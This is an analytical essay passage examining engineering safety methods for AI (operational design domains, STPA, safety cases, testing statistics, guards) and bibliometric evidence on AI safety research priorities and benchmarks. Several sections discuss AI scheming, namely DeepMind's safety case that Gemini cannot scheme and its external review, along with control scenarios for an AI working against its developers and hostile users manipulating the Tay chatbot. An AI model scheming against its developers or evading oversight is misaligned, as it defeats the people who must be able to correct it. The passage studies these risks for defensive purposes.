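But this compares the best available choices, and a real funder may not recognize the best project. Suppose a specialist panel chooses between two projects in its own field, one that would prevent 10 units of harm and one that would prevent 2, and picks the better one 90% of the time. On average it prevents 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 2 = 9.2 units. A general panel chooses from a wider field, where the better project would prevent 12 units and the worse one 2. But because it knows less about each subject, it picks the better one only 60% of the time, and prevents 0.6 × 12 + 0.4 × 2 = 8 units on average. These numbers are invented, and others would favour the general panel, so the example shows only that the answer depends on how well people judge projects. Harding and Kirk-Giannini assume that people judge them accurately when they describe a community that ranks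 every project by its merits.

The definition determines which projects belong to the field, but it does not guarantee that ranking either. A funder could accept the definition and still give all the money to one kind of harm.

Some testimony supports the causal claim. Brent Mittelstadt of the Oxford Internet Institute wrote, on a page that also carries Tasioulas's comments, that the summit had defined safety narrowly, around long-term existential risks, cybersecurity and terrorism. In his view, it had therefore effectively ignored a decade of research on AI ethics and regulation. Tasioulas was describing the declaration and Mittelstadt the summit's focus, which may be why they seem to disagree about how broad the event was. If Mittelstadt is right, a narrow definition did exclude experts, as Harding and Kirk-Giannini would predict, but this doesn't show that listening to those experts would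 have reduced harm.

### One name and many measurements

Harms can all count as safety matters even if evaluators measure them differently, just as blood pressure and depression both belong to medicine. Weidinger and colleagues want evaluators to be more systematic and to standardize their tests, but they use different methods at different layers of evaluation. Evaluators can count false statements with an automated test, for example, but they need another method to establish whether a country's voters trust the news.

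Combining the results into one number can hide what people need to know. Suppose model A scores 95 out of 100 for refusing to help with weapons and 45 for treating groups equally, while model B scores 70 on both. Both models average 70, but a government worried about terrorism and a bank choosing a model for loan decisions should not regard them as equally safe.

Harding and Kirk-Giannini want the field to rank projects by how much harm they prevent. A funder with enough money for only one project would then have to compare fewer unfair loan refusals with a slightly lower chance of losing control of AI. Health economists face a similar problem and often compare treatments by the years of healthy life they add, but that measure would miss most of the harm in an unfair refusal. Harding and Kirk-Giannini do not propose an equivalent for AI. Without one, people who agree that every harm is a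 safety matter can still disagree about which to work on first.

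## Whether engineering safety methods work on general-purpose models

AI developers can adopt the engineers' meaning of safety only if they can show that a system is safe in that sense. Rueß and Burton explain that engineers used to trace most dangerous malfunctions to random hardware failures or design faults, so they could model how a fault in one component would spread to others. With a trained model on a public road, danger can also come from situations that nobody foresaw and behaviour that nobody programmed. The engineers' methods also assume that a system has a known use, but a general-purpose model's use isn't fixed in advance.

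### Operational design domains

Carmakers limit what they have to prove by using an operational design domain, the stated conditions under which a system should work. If a maker restricts its self-driving car to motorways in clear weather, it need not show that the car is safe in a snowy city. This method requires conditions that engineers can describe in advance and that the system can recognize.

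Khlaaf proposed writing such domains for AI systems in general, using five categories: the application, the people involved, the part of the system through which harm could arise, protected characteristics such as race, and the assets at stake. An assessor goes through the combinations and asks what could go wrong in each. For an image model that detects skin cancer, an assessor who combines "human health", "training data" and "race" can identify the hazard that the training images could include too few patients with darker skin, causing the model to miss their cancers.

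Khlaaf's sample lists contain 17 areas of application, 8 roles people play and 19 protected characteristics. That makes 2,584 combinations, not counting the parts of the system or the assets. A single application has 152. Khlaaf therefore wants a separate risk assessment for each use of a general-purpose model, and notes that aviation regulators certify a particular aircraft design, never a "generic" vehicle.

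Khlaaf illustrated the scheme with three hazards but did not test whether it helps assessors find more hazards. The scheme also leaves open how to estimate a hazard's likelihood, because developers design how a model learns but not what it learns.

A language model may also be unable to detect whether it is inside its domain. A car can detect rain, but *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) gives the example of a chatbot asked to rewrite a text. A program guarding the chatbot may be unable to distinguish a user improving their English from one plagiarizing an essay, because both could send the same words.

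### Hazard analysis

Once engineers have defined a domain, they look for the hazards in it. Khlaaf considers failure modes and effects analysis unsuitable for software because the method relies on measured rates of random failure.

A chatbot usually picks its words partly by chance, so it may answer the same question well one day and badly the next. The chance of a bad answer also depends on the question, so developers cannot assume that a failure rate measured on one set of questions applies to another. With relays, engineers might measure the failure rate of a sample and assume that it applies to others from the same factory.

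Other techniques, such as hazard and operability studies, do not need failure rates. In these studies, engineers ask what would happen if each output of a system were late, wrong or absent. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest that for AI, engineers may also need to ask what would happen if an output "is a lie" or "is biased".

Several recent trials used System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which grew out of Leveson's work. Analysts list the losses they want to avoid and draw a diagram of who or what controls each part of the system. Then they take each control action, such as an engineer approving code that an AI agent wrote, and ask whether it could be dangerous in any of four ways:

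- Nobody takes the action when it is needed.
- Somebody takes it when it is harmful.
- It comes too early, too late or in the wrong order.
- It stops too soon or goes on too long.

If an engineer approves the code before a monitor finishes checking it, the approval comes too early, even though neither the engineer nor the monitor has failed.

Bloomfield and Rushby report that Jatho and colleagues applied STPA to a prescription drug monitoring system based on machine learning and to a facial recognition system for criminal justice, and found previously unrecognized hazards in both. But both systems have a fixed job. In *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, Mylius (2025) tried the method on frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models. Mylius took a published scenario about controlling an AI system that might work against its developers, derived a list of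 unsafe control actions, and concluded that STPA can find causes of accidents that less structured analysis may miss. The scenario already specified a particular deployment to analyse, which a model on its own would not.

In another trial, *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applied STPA to a tool that uses a language model to analyse hazards. The trial found hazards including unlogged calls to the model, a report emailed with unresolved errors, and a tampered description that could steer the analysis. These are all problems in the software around the model. An analyst can find them without understanding the model, but they don't show what the model itself might do.

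These trials show that analysts can use STPA on systems containing AI, but they do not measure whether the systems had fewer accidents afterwards. Companies had also been slow to adopt such methods. Mylius wrote in 2025 that the frontier AI companies had all published safety frameworks, but that none described a structured hazard analysis in detail.

Bloomfield and Rushby think hazard analysis is feasible when an AI system has a specific function. Analysts can predict many hazards from the function and its setting, and can ask what a careless or malicious person might do in the same job. In 2016 Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that learned from its conversations on Twitter. Hostile users taught it racist abuse within a day, and Microsoft shut it down. Bloomfield and Rushby say the company should have anticipated this. For a language model with no specific function, analysts would have to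 consider every job anyone might give it.

### Safety cases

*The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) reports that Britain's nuclear industry adopted safety cases in 1965, after the Windscale reactor fire of 1957. A regulator sets a goal, and the operator must argue, with evidence, that a particular system meets it in a particular setting. This suits technologies that change faster than detailed rules can. But the review of the 2006 loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod in Afghanistan warned that safety cases can become mere paperwork. Habli and colleagues also acknowledge that there is little robust evidence that safety cases work as regulation.

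*Safety Cases* (Clymer et al., 2024) applied the method to advanced AI. A developer can argue that a model is unable to cause a catastrophe, that safeguards would stop it, that it can be trusted not to try, or that people should defer to the judgement of other trustworthy AI systems. The paper rated sixteen more detailed arguments, none of which got the top rating on all three criteria: how soon a developer could make the argument, how much confidence it could give, and whether it would still work for very powerful systems.

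Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, criticise this line of work for borrowing the engineers' term but too little of their practice. Engineers base the argument that an aircraft engine is safe on decisions they made throughout its development, and tests such as firing birds into it are only one part of that argument. Clymer and colleagues concentrate on the decision to deploy a finished model, so a developer's case can consist of having looked for dangerous behaviour and found none. Another published example cited evidence that a system posed no risk of new cyberattacks, but didn't argue how the evidence supported that claim. The dispute is partly about emphasis, since Clymer and colleagues say developers could adapt their framework to decisions about further training.

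The BIG ("balanced, integrated and grounded") argument of Habli and colleagues combines four smaller arguments, about ethics, the whole system, models trained for one purpose, and general-purpose models. In the ethics argument, they treat safety as one property among several, to be weighed against values such as fairness and privacy. The argument about a general-purpose model covers its dangerous abilities and the safeguards on them, but it has to connect with the other three. They explain that a model that could help a novice develop a biological weapon does not cause that harm on its own, because someone must also have the motive and the resources.

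Outside reviewers have applied engineering safety standards to one company's published safety case. Google DeepMind had argued that its language model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming, or secretly pursuing goals that its developers did not intend. It argued that a model would need both the stealth of a top human deceiver and an awareness of its own situation to do so, and its tests suggested that Gemini lacked at least one of them. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) describes how six reviewers examined the argument for about a day a week over three months and found several gaps. They used Assurance 2.0, a method that Bloomfield helped to develop, so the review was not a neutral test of the method.

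- DeepMind did not define "severe harm". The reviewers chose a threshold of $1 billion in losses, 100 to 1,000 deaths or thousands of casualties from one incident.
- They could not tell whether "the model" included its tools, memory and safeguards.
- The case covered "internal deployment", which could have meant a few research teams or all of Google, with about 185,000 employees.
- DeepMind published no hazard analysis and no assessment of how rigorous the case needed to be.

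The reviewers also looked for cases of severe harm that had not required stealth. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million computers and cost the UK alone an estimated $2 billion or more. In 2012, a software error at the trading firm Knight Capital sent over four million orders in 45 minutes and lost the firm more than $460 million. CrowdStrike is the better example because Knight Capital's loss falls below the reviewers' threshold for severe harm. Both were accidents, so they show that ordinary oversight can fail, but not that it would miss a clumsy saboteur.

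Barrett and colleagues judged that DeepMind's tests moderately supported the claim that Gemini does not reliably show these abilities on the tests' own tasks, but only weakly supported the claim that it lacks them in deployment. DeepMind may have had unpublished documents that filled some of the gaps. The reviewers could not establish whether the company had used the case to make a decision or only as research.

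### What testing can establish

Barrett and colleagues add that behavioural tests alone cannot justify a high-stakes deployment when nobody understands how the system works inside. Part of the reason is how rare failures must be. Bloomfield and Rushby start from the rule that no catastrophic failure should be expected in the working life of an aircraft type, which may be a billion flights. The failure rate must therefore be below about one per 10⁹ hours.

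By the formula used earlier for the two railway signals, the chance of seeing no dangerous failure in T hours is exp(−λT), where λ is the rate of such failures per hour. To be 95% confident that λ is below 10⁻⁹, testers need a T so long that a system with exactly that rate would have only a 5% chance of getting through it without a failure:

exp(−10⁻⁹ × T) = 0.05, so T = −ln(0.05) × 10⁹ ≈ 3 × 10⁹ hours.

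One system would have to run without failure for about 340,000 years. Bloomfield and Rushby give 115,000 years because they require only an even chance that the next 10⁹ hours will also be failure-free. The table shows how the time falls when many copies run at once.

| Target for dangerous failures | Failure-free hours needed | One system | 1,000 copies | 1 million copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
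| Below 1 per 1,000 hours | 3,000 | 4 months | 3 hours | 11 seconds |
| Below 1 per million hours | 3 million | 340 years | 4 months | 3 hours |
| Below 1 per billion hours | 3 billion | 340,000 years | 340 years | 4 months |

Even the strictest target seems achievable with a large enough fleet, and chatbots have enormous fleets. A model with 700 million weekly users, each holding one conversation a week, would complete three billion conversations in just over four weeks.

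A period of public use without dangerous failures would establish less about a model's safety than it appears to. The developer would have to know which conversations led to harm, and a patient who takes a dose made up by the model at home may never report it. Users would also bear the risk that the developer was trying to measure. One dangerous failure would end the demonstration, and the developer would have to start again with each new version of the model.

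Running many copies of a model in parallel in a laboratory avoids exposing users to failures, but it helps only if each copy gets fresh inputs sampled from what real users would send. A million copies answering the same thousand questions provide little more evidence than one copy. Bloomfield and Rushby say that typical benchmarks are not statistically valid tests, partly for this reason. With proper sampling, 3,000 uses without a failure would support a claim that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000, which may be enough where mistakes do little damage.

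Even a perfect sample describes only the inputs that people were sending at the time. Suppose a chatbot gives dangerous advice in 1 of every 1,000 answers about a certain cleaning chemical and in no other answers. If 1 question in a million is about that chemical, the overall rate of dangerous answers is 1 in a billion. If a chain of hardware shops then adopts the chatbot and 1 question in 100 is about the chemical, the rate rises to 1 in 100,000, ten thousand times higher, although the model is the same. Someone who wants the dangerous advice will ask only about the chemical, and has a 63% chance of getting it at least once in 1,000 independent attempts.

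Fixing each failure as it appears may not help much either. Bloomfield and Rushby borrow an example from Koopman, a specialist in the safety of self-driving cars. One system has 100 serious faults, each of which causes a failure once in 100 million uses. Another has 100,000 faults, each of which causes a failure once in 100 billion uses. Both systems fail about once in a million uses. After a billion uses, the developers of the first system will have seen nearly all of its faults. The developers of the second will have seen about 1%, so even if they repair those perfectly, the system will fail almost as often as before.

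Aircraft makers need less testing because they study the design first. If they are 95% confident that a system contains no faults, n hours of testing without a failure let them predict another 10n failure-free hours, whereas testing alone would let them predict only n. They therefore need 10,000 hours of failure-free tests to be confident about the 100,000 hours that a new fleet might fly in its first year, and that year's flying then supports a prediction for the next. Their initial confidence comes from understanding how the system works. Bloomfield and Rushby consider such understanding infeasible for trained models, whose behaviour depends on millions or billions of numbers that nobody chose individually.

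### Conventional safeguards around an untrusted model

Developers who cannot establish that a model is reliable enough can try to build a system whose safety does not depend on it. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend a guard, which, like Winther and Fredriksen's monitor, checks what the AI is doing and can override it. The guard needs a safety rule that a program can check, trustworthy information about the world, and a safe action to take when the check fails. All three are available for a drone that must stay inside a fixed area. Conventional navigation equipment can locate the drone, and a conventional guidance system can steer it back, even if the AI flies badly.

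A guard on a self-driving car lacks trustworthy information about pedestrians, because recognizing them itself takes machine learning. In the last 5.6 seconds before an Uber test car hit Elaine Herzberg, its software variously classified her as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. A guard that relied on the same classifications would have made the same mistakes.

Bloomfield and Rushby propose adding layers of protection, as nuclear plants do. A second AI system, ideally with its own sensors, could deal smoothly with most of the main system's mistakes, and an emergency brake that doesn't use machine learning would back up both. They also propose "micro-ODDs", small operational design domains that each have their own guard. The guard for slow traffic might use radar and the brakes, while the one for motorways might use longer-range cameras and control the car's speed.

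Engineers cannot calculate the safety of a layered system simply by multiplying the failure rates of its layers. If the main system and its guard each fail once in 10,000 uses, they fail together once in 100 million only if their failures are independent. Bloomfield and Rushby know of no feasible way to establish that independence, and a scene that causes one vision system to fail may well cause another to fail.

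How well a guard can protect people from a language model's mistakes depends on the task. When the model writes a program or a plan, a conventional tool can often check the result, so it does not matter how the model produced it. Without such a tool, developers may ask the model to criticize and improve its own work. Bloomfield and Rushby cite a trial in which a language model used this method to extract data from materials science papers with a precision of about 90%. That is useful to a scientist who can check the results, but about one extracted item in ten was wrong.

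They are more sceptical of safeguards inside the model, which depend on the same understanding of the situation as the answers they are meant to check. They also fear that as models improve, developers will come to trust them and remove the external checks.

### Specifying a use when nobody can specify the model

Dobbe's conclusion that "safe general-purpose AI" is an oxymoron follows from how engineering safety methods set requirements. In *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*, Dobbe argues that people can state safety goals only for a whole system in its setting, and must then derive each component's requirements from those goals. A general-purpose model has no particular setting, so there is nothing to derive its requirements from. Dobbe also draws on Leveson's "curse of flexibility". The strength of steel limits what a bridge builder can attempt, but software has no such limit, so developers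 can keep adding functions until nobody understands what the program should do. For many safety-critical settings, Dobbe recommends simpler models, or other solutions that engineers can analyse.

One reply is that a company can specify a use even when nobody can specify the model. Suppose a pharmacy wants a general-purpose model to answer questions about medicines. It could have the model choose a passage from the approved leaflets, and have an ordinary program block any reply that does not match a leaflet word for word. This would stop the model from giving a customer an invented dose, but the model could still choose the leaflet for the wrong medicine, so the pharmacy would need a further check, such as asking the customer to confirm the medicine's name. Bloomfield and Rushby make a similar point about a medical advice system, which does not need to ask its model about chemical weapons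 and should be unable to do so.

Kroll and colleagues likewise say that real AI systems are not too novel to assess, though their definition of a system includes the people and organizations around a model as well as the software. Dobbe's position is close to this, since the brief also recommends studying models in their setting to decide what limits they need once people do use them. The oxymoron is therefore a good objection to calling a model safe for everything, but a poor objection to calling a particular service built on it safe.

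The reply helps less with a chatbot that the public can use for anything, or a model that anyone can download, because the developer has not chosen the use. The developer can still specify a hazard, as Google DeepMind did with scheming. But Barrett and colleagues found that even a safety case about one hazard inside one company was incomplete without a description of which employees would use the model, for what purpose, and who would oversee it.

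## Evidence on whether the grouping distorted research priorities

Engineering methods can make particular AI services safer only if someone funds and does the work. Critics of the way "AI safety" groups its subjects say the grouping has diverted money and people from the work that matters most. They make three separate complaints, which people often conflate.

| Complaint | Evidence that would support it |
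|---|---|
| Crowding out: existential risk took money and people from engineering work on robust systems | Researchers or grants moving from robustness to existential risk, while similar groups without the new money stayed with robustness |
| Dilution: everyday harms took money and people from work on catastrophe | Grants or posts intended for catastrophic risk going to subjects such as bias or offensive text |
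| Mislabelling: funders paid for capability research as safety | Grant records showing that safety money bought work that mainly made models more capable |

The crowding-out complaint is that catastrophe got too much attention, while the dilution complaint is that it got too little. Both could be true of different funders. The studies below mostly count published papers, which are indirect evidence of how funding moved or whether researchers changed subjects.

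### Crowding out

In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) looked at what safety researchers work on. They searched Web of Science and Scopus, two databases of mainly peer-reviewed research, for papers that combined a term for AI, a word beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align", and a term for some stage in a system's life, such as "design" or "deploy". The search found 2,666 papers, and following citations from 11 influential papers added 117. They kept the 383 that were mainly about AI, gave safety as a reason for the work and offered lessons beyond one narrow application.

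The most common risk that Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh found, in 110 papers, was that a model performs badly on noisy or unusual data. Only 20 papers fell under "undesirable behaviour", which covers machines that resist correction or rewrite themselves and includes the few papers that discuss extinction directly. Algorithms were developed and tested in 115 papers, while 15 papers were philosophical and 7 tested systems in the real world. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh conclude that safety research covers far more than existential risk and naturally extends older engineering work.

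The review's selection of papers favours that result. "Robust" was one of the search terms, while "dependable", "fault-tolerant" and "fair" were not. The search also ended on 1 November 2023 and left out most preprints, company reports and posts on forums such as LessWrong, where people worried about extinction often publish. On the other hand, the rule against narrow applications probably removed much of the safety engineers' own work, because they usually assess one kind of system at a time. Many of the 110 papers on noisy data would count as reliability research in the 2004 taxonomy, which separates reliability from safety.

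*Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026), by the same two researchers, filled part of this gap. It added 1,397 papers, collected up to July 2025, from individual researchers and 35 organizations, including Anthropic, OpenAI and MIRI. Robustness was still the most prominent kind of method in the enlarged collection, even though we would expect the output of groups like these to show it if existential risk had pushed out robustness. The most common risk changed from noisy data to systems that their designers had specified or understood badly. One of the two researchers assigned all the categories from titles and abstracts alone, and the collection still left out blog posts.

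Other counts also show growth. According to *Multi-Dimensional Knowledge Profiling with Large-Scale Literature Database and Hierarchical Retrieval* (2026), safety and robustness had the steepest rise in papers and citations of any AI topics between 2020 and 2025. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) reviews 112 studies on safety cases for AI, of which few appeared before 2020, somewhat more from 2021 to 2023, and many more from 2024. Concern about catastrophe may have caused some of that rise, since Clymer and colleagues and Google DeepMind both adopted the engineers' safety cases to argue about severe harm.

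The growth of robustness research does not rule out crowding out, because the field might have grown even faster without competition from work on existential risk. Almost every subject in machine learning was growing. The ten conferences studied in *Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, 2026) accepted almost three times as many papers in 2025 as in 2020.

In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues (2024) study the community built around existential risk that Ahmed described at the Stanford workshop in 2023. They illustrate how people might have changed direction with an imagined computer science student who wants to think about the ethics of technology, joins a campus group, reads Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and goes on to build language models at a company. They also report that in 2022 Sam Bankman-Fried committed large sums to the community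 through the FTX Future Fund, which closed when his cryptocurrency exchange went bankrupt.

Forums, career advice and grants could plausibly redirect careers. But they would crowd out engineering work on robust systems only if the students they influenced would otherwise have done that work. A student who cares about ethics might equally have gone into fairness research or taken an ordinary programming job.

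### Attention to present harms

Critics also complain that existential risk distracts researchers from harms that AI is already doing, especially to minorities. Silva and Oduro provide the best figures on this. They used a language model to sort 69,290 papers, by title and abstract, into ethics, safety, reliability and general machine learning. They defined safety narrowly, as work on aligning, understanding or securing highly capable systems. When a second model disagreed with the first, one of the researchers checked the abstract, and sided with the original label in 96 of 131 cases.

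| Papers at ten conferences | 2020 | 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| All subjects | 6,946 | 20,160 | 2.9 times |
| Ethics | 318 | 1,213 | 3.8 times |
| Ethics papers focused on race | 17 | 69 | 4.1 times |
| Safety, narrowly defined | 34 | 1,282 | 38 times |

Safety research overtook ethics research, but ethics research still grew slightly faster than the conferences as a whole. At the seven general conferences on machine learning and language, however, its share had fallen to 4.2% by 2025.

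Silva and Oduro also found that none of the 2,182 safety papers from the six years named Black communities in its abstract. They acknowledge that this is partly because their definitions classify most research on social bias as ethics. They therefore checked the wording of all 254 papers focused on race, in any category, and found that only 3 described racial harm in the vocabulary of safety. This is good evidence that safety researchers left the subject to others, but the number of papers on race grew faster than the conferences did, so it doesn't show that safety researchers reduced the amount of work on it.

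Silva and Oduro classify general improvements in robustness as reliability rather than safety. The reliability category would be the most useful one for testing whether work on existential risk crowded out engineering work, but they do not report it year by year.

### Dilution

In AI, the worry is that bias and offensive text take up attention needed to prevent catastrophes. Fearnley and Habli mention a similar worry in psychology, that stretching the concept of harm to cover everyday experiences risks trivializing severe cases.

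Some counts of papers seem to support the claim that the grouping distorted research priorities. *Brainrot* (2026), a paper about deskilling and addiction as neglected risks of AI, estimates that leading conferences published about 600 papers on AI safety in 2022 and more than 2,000 in 2025. The main topics were information hazards, such as models that reveal private data, and discrimination and hate speech. Malicious actors came third, with far fewer papers. By this count, safety made up about 12% of all papers in 2025. Silva and Oduro's figure is 6.4%, largely because they don't count most research on bias and privacy as safety.

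However, a subject can lose share without losing any researchers. "Agent foundations" is theoretical work on how idealized intelligent agents would behave, and much of it comes from people worried about superintelligence. In Silva and Oduro's data, its share of safety papers fell from 17.6% in 2020 to 0.6% in 2025 because the field grew. The number of agent foundations papers barely changed, from 6 out of 34 to about 8 out of 1,282.

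Only 28 of the 2,182 safety papers were mainly about controlling AI systems, deception by them, tests for dangerous abilities or biological weapons. Silva and Oduro had already put most papers on everyday harms in another category, so those harms cannot explain the low number. Seventy-two percent of the safety papers were about interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), red teaming or training models to be aligned. Some of this work could help prevent a catastrophe. A tool that exposes a model's plans might reveal that it is deceiving its developers, but the paper describing the tool could count only once, under interpretability. Silva and Oduro also left out company reports, where developers publish many of their tests for dangerous abilities.

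The same figure weakens the complaint that this research crowded out work on robustness. Research this rare at the main conferences can hardly have displaced robustness work there, although it may have drawn money and people away from it elsewhere.

### Capability research paid for as safety

Mislabelling is hard to detect because one project can make a model both safer and more capable. For example, training a chatbot to follow instructions makes it easier both to steer away from harm and to sell.

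*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) compared five AI companies with six American universities. Of their 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025, it classed 1,178 as safety or reliability research. The companies increasingly concentrated on alignment and testing models before release, while research on ethics and bias came mostly from universities. Only 4% of the companies' papers on generative AI, and 6% of the universities', dealt with areas such as medicine, finance, misinformation and persuasion.

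Strauss and colleagues blame commercial incentives and the influence of ideas about existential risk, but do not test either explanation. The two are hard to separate because either would lead to a lot of work on alignment. A company might fund that work because obedient models sell, or because its staff fear losing control of future ones. Strauss and colleagues point out that applied alignment research helped make OpenAI's and Anthropic's products prominent, which fits the commercial explanation. Published papers may also misrepresent what companies study, since companies have reason to withhold embarrassing findings about their products.

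A disagreement between two classifications of papers gives some idea of how much ordinary research could be counted as safety research. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, searched 102,329 conference papers for keywords and used a language model to remove irrelevant ones, which left 6,442 on safety or ethics. Silva and Oduro matched 1,882 of the safety papers with their own data and compared the labels.

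| Silva and Oduro's label | Share of the 1,882 papers |
|---|---|
| General machine learning | 32.1% |
| Reliability | 31.0% |
| Safety | 27.3% |
| Ethics | 9.6% |

About 600 papers counted as safety research under one scheme and as general machine learning under the other. Silva and Oduro explain that these papers use the vocabulary of safety in another sense. In "conservative" reinforcement learning, for example, a program that learns by trial and error avoids actions that its data cover poorly, which may just help it score better. A funder with a loose definition could easily pay for such work as safety research. But the comparison does not show who funded the 600 papers or what the funders thought they were buying, so it shows only that such work could be mislabelled. The charge of safetywashing is a separate issue and concerns evaluation.

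### Whether the shared name helped

The grouping may instead have brought money and people to robustness and fairness. Krueger recalls that the broader meaning of safety attracted researchers who did not work on extinction. The US National Science Foundation's programme on safe learning systems mostly funded researchers close to the engineering tradition, so at least one public funder used the word "safe" to support that kind of work. Some of these researchers would no doubt have found grants under another heading, because governments and manufacturers want reliable machines whatever they call the research.

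The hypothesis that the grouping distorted research priorities is less convincing for fairness. The two main conferences on AI ethics began in 2018, several years before the surge in safety papers, and fairness researchers mostly describe their work as fairness rather than safety. Only 63 of the safety papers that Silva and Oduro identified appeared at the three ethics conferences in their sample.

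Roytburg and Miller found that 83.1% of collaborations on papers stayed within either safety or ethics, which suggests that the shared name did not bring the two groups together. They also found that the best-connected 1% of authors lay on 58.0% of the shortest chains of co-authors between the two fields, and concluded that contact between the fields depends on a few individuals.

The division between safety and ethics researchers is real, but some of Roytburg and Miller's other figures make it look less severe. When they repeated the calculation with the "safety" and "ethics" labels shuffled at random, the top 1% of authors still lay on 52.9% of the chains. Most of that concentration therefore comes from a few people having very many co-authors, as happens in many sciences. A chain of five steps or fewer connected 16.9% of pairs with one safety and one ethics researcher, but only 15.0% of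 pairs of ethics researchers. Of the 4,564 authors with at least two papers, 51% had used keywords from both fields. Roytburg and Miller did not treat dependability engineers as a separate group, so their network cannot be used to determine whether the name "safety" brought those engineers into contact with machine learning researchers.

Safety and ethics papers may be converging in their writing, even though researchers in the two fields mostly work apart. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh compared abstracts year by year using a computer measure of similarity and found that safety papers were becoming more like ethics papers. They caution that researchers' use of AI writing tools could be making all scientific prose more alike.

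### A closer test

Counts of papers and co-authors show where effort went, but settling any of the complaints also requires an estimate of where it would otherwise have gone. Investigators could use grant records to make that estimate, by comparing groups that narrowly won a safety grant from a funder worried about extinction with groups that narrowly missed one. In an invented example, each set of groups publishes 40 papers a year on robustness before the decision. Afterwards the winners publish 45 and the losers 60. The losers' output is roughly what the winners would have published without the money, so the comparison suggests that the grants reduced the winners' output by 15 robustness papers a year, although a count of the winners' papers alone would make the grants look helpful.

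The collapse of the FTX Future Fund could serve a similar purpose because it ended grants for reasons unrelated to the quality of the research. Investigators could check whether groups that lost this money turned to robustness more often than similar groups with other funders. But either comparison would measure the effect of a funder's money and priorities, not the effect of the name.

An experiment that varied only the name would come closest to testing whether the grouping distorted research priorities. A funder could write one call for proposals, give it two titles, such as "AI safety" and "Dependable machine learning", and send each university department one version at random. If the "AI safety" version attracted fewer proposals on fault tolerance, that would support the complaint about crowding out. If it attracted more, that would suggest the shared name helps such work. The funder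 could also count proposals on catastrophe, everyday harms and plain capability. Reviewers could then score the same proposals under either title to show whether the name changes which ones win. The main limitation is that researchers now have a decade of associations with "AI safety", so the result might differ from the effect the name had in 2016.

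## Evidence on whether the grouping distorted evaluation

Using "safety" to cover reliability, security and fairness could also have affected how researchers test AI systems. A developer can improve one of them, report a better safety score, and leave readers thinking that another has improved. Some published tests make this mistake easy. Other faults in AI tests, such as wrong answer keys, would exist under any name, so they are not evidence against the grouping.

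### Safety scores that follow capability

In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) checked how far scores on safety benchmarks simply reflect how capable a model is. One of them, Dan Hendrycks, had co-written the broad research plan of 2021, *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*. In the 2024 paper, they proposed defining the field more narrowly, as a set of research goals that can be measured separately from general capability, and warned that safetywashing is easy without that separation.

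The study began with the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks, covering subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. It rescaled each benchmark so that the models' scores had an average of 0 and a variance of 1, then used principal component analysis to find the weighted sum of the twelve scores that varied most from model to model. This sum, the capability score, accounted for 70.8% of the variation in the results. The small Qwen-1.5 0.5B scored −7.56 and the much larger Mixtral 8x22B scored 4.85.

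Next they ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, and calculated the Spearman correlation between the capability ranking and each safety ranking. For n models with no ties, the correlation is 1 − 6Σd²/(n(n² − 1)), where d is the difference between a model's two ranks. Suppose two rankings of five models are the same except that two neighbours swap places. Then Σd² is 2 and the correlation is 1 − 12/120 = 0.9, or 90%. Identical rankings give 100% and opposite rankings give −100%.

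For comparison, the capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another. Ren and colleagues treated any correlation below 40% as low. The table shows some of their results, with every benchmark scored so that higher means safer.

| Benchmark | What earns a good score | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Answering questions about long passages | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognizing everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
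| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that another language model rates highly | 78.7% |
| GPQA | Answering graduate-level science questions | 77.7% |
| Chatbot Arena | Giving answers that users prefer | 62.1% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups alike in decisions such as loans | 33.2% |
| CrowS-Pairs | Avoiding American stereotypes | 28.5% |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the answer the user wants | −66.8% |
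| WMDP, biosecurity | Not knowing facts useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks were closely correlated with capability. Most of the benchmarks near the top of the table reward correct or helpful answers. In the 2004 taxonomy, a high score on such a benchmark is at best evidence of reliability, and it is relevant to safety only where a wrong answer could do grave harm.

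GPQA is an example of how an ordinary exam can end up on a list of safety tests. Its makers hoped its hard questions would help researchers study how people can supervise an AI system that knows more than they do. A researcher could give people questions they cannot answer alone and see whether a new method helps them get the truth from a model. That experiment would test supervision, but the model's own score on the exam would still only measure how much science it knows.

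Another case is BBQ, a benchmark for bias. Half of its questions cannot be answered from the text, such as which of two patients, one slim and one obese, has had healthy habits recently. A model that picks the slim patient is relying on a stereotype. The other half supplies the missing information, so a model only has to read carefully. Scores on the unanswerable half correlated with capability at −37.3%, and scores on the answerable half at 76.8%. BBQ's makers had presented the answerable half as a point of comparison, but Ren and colleagues report that Google DeepMind used it as a safety metric.

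### Why a valid test can follow capability

A high correlation with capability does not by itself make a safety test invalid. Suppose three chatbots, from least to most capable, answer 1,000 questions about drug doses and get 100, 50 and 10 wrong. The rank correlation between safety and capability is 100%. But if patients take the doses without checking them, the third chatbot is safer than the first in this use, whatever caused the improvement.

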